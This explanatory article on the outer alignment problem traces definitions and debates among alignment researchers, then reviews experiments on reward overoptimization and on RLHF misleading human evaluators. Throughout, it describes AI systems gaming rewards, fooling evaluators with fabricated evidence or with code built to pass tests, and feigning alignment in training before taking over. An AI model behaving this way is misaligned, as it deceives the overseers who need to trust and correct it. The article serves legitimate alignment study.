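# The outer alignment problem: whether the specified objective matches designers' intent

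## What outer alignment means

Outer alignment is the match between the objective that developers use to train an AI system and what they want the system to do. Developers of modern AI systems choose a numerical score rather than programming behavior line by line, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. If an unwanted behavior scores as high as the wanted one, training can produce the unwanted behavior even when the algorithm works correctly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this the outer alignment problem and distinguished it from inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system takes on the objective.

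### How a score shapes a model

A neural network is a long calculation whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. Training requires a measure of how well the network is doing. This can be a loss function, which measures error and should be low, or a reward function, which measures success and should be high.

In the first phase of training a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word in a text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent calculates a small change to each parameter that would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats the process on the next batch of text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's actions and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Either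 way, the developers' intentions affect the parameters only through these numbers. Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion that training uses to select between possible models the base objective.

Predicting the next word is a stand-in for something else. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt. A model with no other training may well continue a rude forum thread rudely. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

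P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a two-point lead for A gives 88 percent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behavior.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modeling as a way to separate what to achieve from how to achieve it. The approach assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Neither assumption always holds. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand whose reward came from human judgments. It learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the evaluator thought it was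 grasping the object.

For a language model in 2026, the "specified objective" has several layers. The top layer is a written document that describes the intended behavior. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic issued a new 23,000-word constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The next layer consists of preference data, from people and other models that compare answers, and the reward model that generalizes from those data. Automated graders supply further scores. Some are programs that run tests on code or check a mathematical answer, and others are language models that mark a response against a rubric.

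Gradient descent optimizes a model for scores, not for written instructions. The company's intent can therefore be lost when it writes its constitution, and again when the constitution is turned into scores. If a well-written constitution requires honesty but raters prefer confident answers, the base objective favors confidence.

### Earlier statements of the problem

The worry is much older than machine learning. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the worry to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he imagined a machine that plans wars by playing a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from the country's actual goals, the machine may win by those rules while sacrificing the nation's survival.

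The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "perverse instantiation" for a system meeting the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers meant. A system told to make people smile, for example, might paralyze their facial muscles into permanent grins. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) added that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions need not act on them, and explored how machines could learn what to value from labeled examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) brought the subject into mainstream machine learning. It sorted accidents by whether they come from a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, or the learning process itself.

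The "reward-result gap" of Leike and colleagues often appears in this lineage, though it concerns inner alignment. It is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the trained agent appears to optimize, as inferred from its behavior. The gap can exist even when the reward model is right, for instance because the agent explored too little. In their scheme, outer alignment corresponds to the accuracy of the reward model, and they see it as an advantage of reward modeling that developers can examine this accuracy and the gap separately.

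### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues define solving the outer alignment problem as making the base objective match what the programmers intend. This is the same problem Wiener worried about. They needed a second term, inner alignment, because a trained network can itself become an optimizer whose objective differs from the base objective.

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones that score well. Most of what it produces is not an optimizer, just as a bottle cap doesn't search for anything even though a person searched for a design that would hold water in. But a network might learn to search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to pick plans is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective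 is whatever criterion training happened to find that produced good scores. Once training ends, the network chooses its actions by the mesa-objective, not the base objective. Inner alignment, in the 2019 sense, means closing the gap between the two.

The 2019 paper uses evolution as an analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans care about other things and sometimes decide to have no children. Its authors concede that the comparison is loose, and it serves mainly to show that such a gap is possible.

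### A wrong objective and a wrong goal

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the standard example of outer misalignment, an agent they trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

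Krakovna and colleagues trace the loop to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. The targets in the lagoon gave a reward on every lap. One form of shaping avoids this problem by assigning each position a value, called its potential, and rewarding the agent by the change in potential, which is negative when the potential falls. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, these rewards add up to zero over a lap that ends where it began.

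For the opposite case, Hubinger and colleagues offer a thought experiment. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The designers want it to reach doors, and they reward exactly that:

- O_base = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise
- O_alt = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise

Nothing in training separates the two. They part when the doors are blue and the maze contains red objects that are not doors.

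| Where the agent ends up | O_base | O_alt |
|---|---|---|
| Training: at a red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training: at neither a door nor anything red | 0 | 0 |
| New maze: at a blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze: at a red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

An agent that learned O_alt has a perfect training record but will walk competently past the blue door to a red box. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. Its reward was correct throughout, whereas the boat was rewarded for circling from the start. But behavior alone does not show which kind of failure occurred. If the designers had carelessly written O_alt as the reward, the same walk to the red box would be an outer alignment failure.

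### The 2020 definition

The 2019 account of inner alignment applies only to networks that search, but people soon used "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" more loosely. Hubinger defined both terms more precisely in 2020, partly while arguing with the alignment researcher John Wentworth in the comments on his post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). Under Hubinger's definition, an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. A system is intent aligned if pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes would lead to nothing that people judge bad.

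The terms then fit together as implications:

- outer alignment + inner alignment → intent alignment (for a mesa-optimizer)
- intent alignment + competence in new situations → no bad actions

Outer alignment does not guarantee competence. A medical assistant with exactly the right goal can still misread an unfamiliar label and recommend a lethal dose.

The word "every" makes the test strict. A reward that is the same whatever happens fails, because all models are then optimal, including dangerous ones. The test also concerns only harm, so an objective that rewards a model for producing no output passes, since all its optimal models do nothing. This is quite different from the 2019 wording, which required the objective to match what the programmers intended.

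Maximizing paperclips, the stock example of a disastrous goal, is clearly not an outer aligned objective. The best possible paperclip maximizer turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and more data only makes it better at this.

A model trained on finite data could get a perfect score by memorizing the correct answer to each of a million training questions, yet behave in any way at all on the next one. If such models counted as optimal, no objective could be outer aligned. Hubinger excludes them by assuming "infinite data", which requires an optimal model to give the best answer on every input it ever meets, both in training and after release. No developer can arrange this, but the idealization sets aside the question of how a model generalizes, so that outer alignment depends only on the objective.

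Reinforcement learning fits this idealization poorly because an agent's actions determine what data it gets. The boat that stays in the lagoon, for example, never encounters the finish line. Hubinger therefore considers the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected score, in the environment that the model actually encounters over its existence. He grants that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then starts to break down as a concept. This is a real problem for agents that work on computers, such as a coding agent whose code is scored by a test suite. If the score ignores everything else the agent does, some optimal agents do harm along the way, so the objective is not outer aligned. But the definition can't determine whether the objective is aligned if the score is undefined for anything outside the code.

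### Whether the training data is part of the objective

Wentworth draws the boundary between outer and inner alignment differently. Reinforcement learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected reward, and that expectation is taken over a distribution, in practice the training environment. Suppose a trained model behaves badly after release. If it was optimal in training, then a bad model scored highest on the objective as applied to the training data, and outer alignment failed. Otherwise, a better-scoring model existed and the optimizer failed to find it. So once outer alignment holds, inner alignment failures can come only from imperfect optimization.

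On this view, birth control is an outer alignment failure of evolution, because reproductive fitness in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one. The agent that seeks red things is also an outer alignment failure. A model that recognizes when it is in training, behaves well there and turns malicious after release is another, provided that it was optimal in training.

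Hubinger replied, "I disagree with this definition of outer alignment." His definition concerns the objective function in the abstract, while Wentworth's covers the whole training process. With unlimited data, the malicious model would have to misbehave on some scored input and would lose score for it, so for Hubinger deception is always an inner alignment failure. Richard Ngo objected that no training environment ever matches the real world, so Wentworth's definition would in practice make every problem after release an outer alignment failure. Wentworth answered that the environments need not be identical, but training has to be robust to the differences that matter.

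Wentworth also objected to the idealization of infinite data. He considered a system that reads MRI scans for cancer. With infinite data, identical images would recur with different diagnoses, because a scan does not contain enough information to determine the diagnosis. The system must therefore give the more frequent answer. If a certain image means cancer in 30 percent of training cases but 70 percent of cases at a new hospital, the best answer changes, so it still depends on the distribution even with infinite data. Hubinger responded that he wanted a definition that sets generalization aside. Wentworth argued that a definition that works only when generalization is not a problem fails to separate outer alignment from generalization.

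Wentworth later updated the post to accept that the others' definitions divide the subject in reasonable places, and revised the argument to say that outer alignment, full optimization and the absence of generalization error are together enough for alignment, whether or not a mesa-optimizer exists. Hubinger agreed that generalization can fail without a mesa-optimizer.

The MRI case is a problem for the phrase "infinite data", but Hubinger's narrower boundary is still useful because it separates failures by what a developer would have to change. Adding mazes with blue doors to the training data would help the red-seeking agent without changing O_base. No amount of extra training on the same course would help the boat, because circling also scores higher on the real course.

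### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Researchers at DeepMind developed a parallel vocabulary around the word "specification", which Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar set out in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019). The ideal specification perfectly describes what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective actually stated, and the revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the agent's behavior. A gap between the ideal and design specifications is an outer alignment failure. Gaps between the design and revealed specifications are a broader category than inner alignment failures because they don't require a mesa-optimizer, and they include the reward-result gap.

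A later term for these failures is specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behavior that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases by 2020. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, which is close to where Wentworth draws the boundary.

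Goal misgeneralization covers failures like the red-door one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies the term when a model in a new situation is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves as if it were pursuing a different one that also fit its training. The model need not contain any explicit goal. In one example, an agent was rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When later paired with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative reward it was receiving. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a capability failure.

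Another of their experiments shows how much training data can affect an agent's behavior when the reward is fixed. An agent earned a point for each apple, lost one for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields for protection. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present. Agents trained on these episodes kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, whereas agents trained on 100-step episodes did not.

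Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) still names specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the two possible sources of misalignment, but draws the line between them differently. A flawed specification now includes training data that gives the wrong incentives. Goal misgeneralization, which in 2022 could occur "even when the specification is correct", is now traced to a specification that fits several goals. The red-door mazes would therefore count as underspecified.

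*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates goal misspecification with outer alignment failure and says it often results from under-specification, while calling goal misgeneralization "related to" inner misalignment. By 2025, Hubinger himself was describing outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Ngo and Rohin Shah have each tried to classify failures more clearly. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two* (2023) summarizes an essay by Alex Turner, who rejects the plan of perfecting an objective and then making a model care only about that objective.

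## Whether the split between outer and inner alignment holds up

Researchers use the split between outer and inner alignment to sort failures by their cause and to plan how to build an aligned system. Both uses have critics, though some who reject the split for sorting failures still see a use for it in planning.

### Sorting failures

Rohin Shah, who led the 2022 work on goal misgeneralization, quizzed a group of ten or more full-time alignment researchers and published the results in January 2023. The quiz described an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. During training, programmers correctly judge whether each change is useful. If it is, they merge it and the system gets a reward. After release, the system builds farms where people must spend all day merging changes that add useless print statements.

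A longer version of the story adds that the system had noticed it was in training, that it wrote useful code only to make the programmers think it was helpful, and that it was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the long version inner misalignment. These answers conflict, because the long version is the short version with more detail. Anyone who is sure that the long version is an inner failure should call the short version either inner or ambiguous. The answers could be consistent if the researchers thought the long version very unlikely, but Shah doubted that they did. He suspected that they were reacting to how he told the story. A description of the training process suggests an outer failure, while a description of the model's thinking suggests an inner one. Most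 failures involve both, so researchers can't classify them this way. The researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question, so the quiz is better evidence of their snap judgments than of their considered views.

A consistent rule is possible, but each rule Shah tried depends on a further choice. One rule compares the system's behavior with the objective developers used. The failure is inner if that objective is how useful a programmer judges the code to be, because the farms violate it, but outer if the objective is the chance that a programmer merges the code, which the farms satisfy. Both objectives fit every reward the programmers gave. A game score like the one in CoastRunners avoids this problem because a program computes it in any state of the game. It also seems odd to judge a model by rewards it would have received in situations that never came up in training,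 since those rewards had no effect on it.

Shah's other rule considers only the feedback that the model actually received. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good and the model still went wrong. This rule is useful in practice because it suggests a remedy, which is better feedback for outer failures and more varied training data for inner ones. But it needs a definition of "good feedback". Feedback might count as good if it rewards good outputs and no bad ones, or it might also have to reward good outputs only when the model chose them for good reasons.

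| Rule | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| The objective was usefulness, as a programmer judges it | Inner | Inner |
| The objective was the chance of a merge | Outer | Outer |
| Good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Good feedback rewards good outputs chosen for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

No row matches the majority's answers. Under the last row, detecting deception also becomes an outer alignment task, though researchers have traditionally treated it as an inner one. And if a few rewards were wrong and the model also generalized badly, someone has to decide how many wrong rewards make the failure an outer one.

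*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) offers several framings of the distinction. The simplest concerns behavior. Developers train a model until it gets high reward, then test it in a new environment without further training. If it acts competently but undesirably, they apply the original reward function to its behavior there. A high score means outer misalignment, and a low score means inner misalignment. This test works for a model that was trained to play Go against programs and now plays against people. It is harder to apply when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

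A framing by causes avoids this problem because it considers only the rewards given in training. A failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect rewards, and inner if it was the model's inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to generalize from data in one way rather than another. Ngo suggests asking how much developers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the misbehavior. If correcting a few examples would have prevented it, the failure is clearly outer. The boundary then moves as technology improves. If developers learned to base rewards on a model's internal activity as well as its actions, they could penalize the farm builder's scheming directly, and not doing so would be an outer failure. Ngo counts this as an advantage because it turns hidden problems into ones that developers can see and fix.

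Ngo mainly uses a framing based on cognition. He defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the value the model assigns to those outcomes. A goal is final if the correlation remains after controlling for other features, so that the model values the feature for its own sake. A model is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and the misalignment is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. A model without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. The definition is hard to apply because it requires finding goals inside a network. Ngo's evidence that this might be possible includes a DeepMind agent trained on the video game Quake III, which had a neuron that activated when the agent's flag was taken.

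These framings assume that training ends before release, but Ngo expects highly capable models to keep learning afterwards. If such a model's goals change easily in response to feedback and it still causes harm, the main cause is the rewards it received after release, and he calls this an online outer alignment failure. If its goals resist feedback, the cause lies earlier, in the original rewards or in the model's biases. There is no natural cutoff between goals that take 10 updates to change and goals that take 100,000. Ngo borrows a practical test from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. The test is whether feedback can change the goals before the model does something irreversible. If a model can disable human control of its training in a few steps, feedback can't correct it in time.

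Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, still defends the split for training in which the reward depends only on outward behavior. He distinguishes two ways a system trained this way can end up with a bad goal. An outer failure occurs when the system is rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and an inner failure occurs when it is rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. In the second case, no other reward for outward behavior would have been better, since the existing one already matched what the programmers wanted to see. Byrnes calls both versions of the quiz inner misalignment because the system was never rewarded for behavior its programmers didn't want.

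This rule is clear and is the same as the third row of the table, but Shah objects that most real failures will still be mixtures. Byrnes himself says that the rule also has a narrow scope. If the reward depends partly on what the system is thinking, then rewarding a bad motive is a fault in both the reward and the system's goal, so the two categories merge. Byrnes thinks developers should be working on rewards of this kind. He defends the split mainly for rewards based on outward behavior alone, which he advises against because he expects them to produce badly misaligned systems.

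### Planning with the split

Shah concluded that people should stop using the split to sort failures, but that it is useful as an outline for a plan. In a podcast interview, Christiano said he mostly used the terms for a two-step strategy of finding an objective that captures what people want, and then building a system that has internalized it and optimizes for nothing else. Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) quotes the interview and rejects the strategy.

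In Turner's example, developers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train the system to find plans with high ratings. Turner argues that if the training succeeds completely, the system will aim for high ratings and make diamonds only as long as that is the best way to be rated highly.

Turner has also illustrated this with two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. They behave alike at first. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates plans that involve being near the teacher, so he works less and spends more time there. He doesn't have to tamper with anything. The same problem arises if the evaluation is hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would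 give a plan after thinking about it for a while.

Shah agreed that this is a real risk for systems that search for highly rated plans, but asked why the alternative would be safer. A mother who tries to instill a love of hard work might instill a love of difficulty instead, and the child would enroll in ever harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers who reward a picture of diamonds because they mistake it for real ones may get a system that wants pictures. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because a system with decent values has no reason to look for mistakes in them, whereas a system that wants ratings looks for mistakes in the evaluator. That difference is real, but it only helps if the values are close to the right ones, since a system that wants pictures of diamonds will use all its intelligence to get them.

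Turner next argues, with 95 percent confidence, that any objective for evaluating real-world plans gives high scores to some plans that have nothing to do with what it was meant to measure. The number of possible plans is enormous, and real-world success, unlike success in chess, has no precise definition. He notes that nobody has found a safe objective even for copying a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. Since people have failed as thoroughly to write safe objectives for simple tasks as for human values, he blames the method rather than the complexity of the goal. He grants one exception. A rule that gives a point for one exact plan and zero for everything else is safe, but the developers must already know the plan.

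A capable system will also find the evaluator's mistakes. Picking the top-rated plan tends to select an overrated one even when the system isn't looking for errors, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The top-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, the top-rated of 1,000 by 3.2, and the top-rated of a million by 4.9. A superintelligent system trying to get high ratings would look for the errors deliberately. Turner isn't reassured by making the evaluator smarter at the same pace as the system, because the system can study how the evaluator works and design plans to mislead it.

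*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) supports part of this more formally. It finds that a proxy reward must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimize, and suggests using learned reward functions as training aids rather than as specifications to optimize. But it also notes that its definitions are conservative, so a proxy that fails them might still be safe with high probability, or under limited optimization.

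Christiano's reply, in comments on a draft of Turner's essay, also lowers the standard. He clarified that the reward only has to track human preferences in situations the system can reach, and only well enough that the system can't predict where the two will differ. An evaluator can therefore have flaws, as long as the system can't find them. This is a much weaker requirement than judging every possible plan correctly, though it becomes harder to meet as the system comes to know more than its evaluator. Turner thinks that even an evaluator somewhat smarter than the system would probably fail.

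### Reward as a tool

Turner also considers an unfoolable evaluator unnecessary, because a reward is a tool for shaping a network's cognition and doesn't have to represent the goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws, but rewarding them leads toward the behavior the trainer wants.

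The mathematics of training fits this description. In the simplest policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning, each action changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The reward R and a fixed step size α determine how far the parameters move, but nothing in the formula makes R the network's goal.

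The targets in CoastRunners were like the treats in the dog-training analogy, but the boat kept hitting them instead of finishing the race. A dog trainer avoids this by stopping the treats for lifted paws once the dog can do more. A reward can therefore differ from the goal without doing harm, but developers still have to know what behavior it will produce.

Turner developed the point about wanting in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those were probably about trash. If the robot later discovers the button, a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would turn the robot into something that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that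 some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions such as exhaustive exploration, which is impractical for a real robot because trying every action would soon destroy it.

Christiano doubted this conclusion. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever will lead to reward should outperform completing the task wherever the two differ, so gradient descent should favor the reward-seeking policy over time. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) cites the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner has since limited the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't plan with an explicit world model. In December 2025 he also withdrew his argument that a network can't learn to seek reward early in training because it has no concept of reward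 yet. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

Hubinger objected that the 2019 paper had already said explicitly that nobody knows how to train a system to pursue a specified reward. That is the inner alignment problem, so he and Turner agree on this point. Turner adds the advice to stop trying to train such a system. If training did produce a system that pursued high ratings, that system would exploit the evaluator. Otherwise, the plans that would get the highest ratings matter much less, because the system isn't searching for them.

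Turner's other reason for giving up on the plan is that human values didn't come about this way. People don't simply pursue whatever activates their brain's reward circuitry. A soldier, for example, may throw himself on a grenade to save his friends. Turner also cites a 1986 medical report on a woman who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain. Using it gave her erotic pleasure, and she spent whole days doing so while neglecting her family and her hygiene. The circuitry is therefore not safe to maximize, and in the terms of the split, most people's values are inner alignment failures. Turner concludes that trying to eliminate inner alignment failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

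He treats this as only about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds in favor of his view. Even that holds only if human values come mostly from reinforcement learning within a lifetime. Christiano thought this unlikely because people's fear of death and their hopes for their children don't seem to match what such learning would produce. Engineers also have options that evolution lacked.

### What remains of the plan

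Hubinger read the plan more loosely than Turner had. In a private exchange, he said the aim was to produce a model with the same goal that the reward function describes. Turner then wrote a dialogue to check that he had understood, and Hubinger called it a reasonable representation of his view. In the dialogue, a person watches an AI system through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin at the end of a maze. The system could fool this person by covering the glass with a convincing video, but it would have no reason to do so if training had simply given it the goal of getting gold coins.

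On this reading, the reward function doesn't have to be unfoolable. The Hubinger of the dialogue still thinks developers should worry about foolable rewards. They would need more reward data to make sure that the system isn't after silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception during training. He cites the simulated robot hand that fooled its evaluators, where the flaw in the evaluation shaped what the system learned. Turner disagrees about the robot hand but objects much less to this version of outer alignment.

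Turner also accepts that, other things being equal, it is better to reward a system for good behavior and penalize it for bad behavior. For chess, he would simply reward winning. But he rejects the search for a reward that stays correct far outside ordinary human experience, however hard a system optimizes it. This objection doesn't apply to most everyday work on rewards, including efforts to catch mistakes in human feedback. He admits that nobody is likely to have a precise theory of how rewards shape a network in time for the most capable systems. Without one, rewarding what looks good is often the best that developers can do.

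Hubinger had by then changed his own approach. In 2021 he proposed that developers write a "training story" for any system they plan to build. It has two parts:

- The training goal describes how the hoped-for model works inside, and why such a model would be desirable.
- The training rationale explains why training will produce that model and not another that scores equally well.

The original plan is one possible training story, whose goal is a model that optimizes the reward function. The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" presuppose that this is the right way to build an aligned model, which Hubinger called "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology." In other training stories, the reward function is part of the rationale. Developers have to explain how it will help produce the model they want, but not show that it would be safe to maximize. For the maze, the goal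 would be a model that recognizes gold coins and heads for them, and the rationale might include training on mazes that also contain silver coins and yellow objects.

Writing the story can expose a gap that is easy to miss when discussing only rewards. For example, some proposals would train AI systems together in environments that reward cooperation. These proposals give reasons to expect cooperation during training, but they don't describe what internal process would keep a model cooperating in new situations.

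## What experiments and deployed models show

Researchers have used simulated feedback, human evaluators and the models that companies release to measure how much damage errors in a reward do once training optimizes for that reward.

### Optimizing a flawed reward

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the true reward.

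Their simpler method was best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimization, which they measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the starting model's. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the results fit

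true reward = d(a − b·d)

where a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero when d = 10. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress while the model lost everything it had gained.

Those values of a and b only illustrate the shape of the curve, since reaching d = 5 would mean picking from about 200 billion answers. The experiment went up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2, and with some proxies the true reward was already falling. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results for larger n. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(a − b·ln d), and moved the model further from its starting point before the true reward rose or fell. Larger proxies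 and more data gave better results. The usual safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence, only had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Simple random error can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real on average, and the true reward would keep rising. For it to fall, the errors must have a different pattern. For example, the proxy might badly overrate unusual answers that were rare in its training data. The language model produced what the proxy rewarded, so the failure lay in the objective. The proxy was wrong because it had generalized badly from the comparisons it was trained on.

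Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and contains no information about the quality of any others. A developer can at most pick the best of those 2M answers, and its quality improves only slowly as M grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable quality by only 41 percent. Once the amount of optimization, K, exceeds roughly ln M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, and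 it accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth in reward with the square root of the KL divergence is in general only an upper bound. It derives the exact gain for the optimal policy, which matches the square root when rewards are normally distributed. It also explains why a weak KL penalty is dangerous. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the proxy overrates an answer by one point, then relative to the others that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be when λ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when λ is 0.1.

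A common remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the resulting loss shrinks with the square root of the number of models, but only if the models' errors cancel out on average. If raters share a preference for confident answers, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to inherit it, and averaging won't remove it.

### When people approve the wrong answers

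The simulated judge in Gao's experiment was right by definition. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human judges, who make mistakes. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program.

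The passage-reading model was trained with one of two reward models. The first was trained on evaluations of arguments from this same task, and the second on the general preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

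| Task and reward | Change in approval, all answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. After training, the first model invented more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent, where previously it might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

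A comparison run points to the reward as the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The original objective was therefore wrong. Generalization made the problem worse, because the programming model's wrong programs passed even the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

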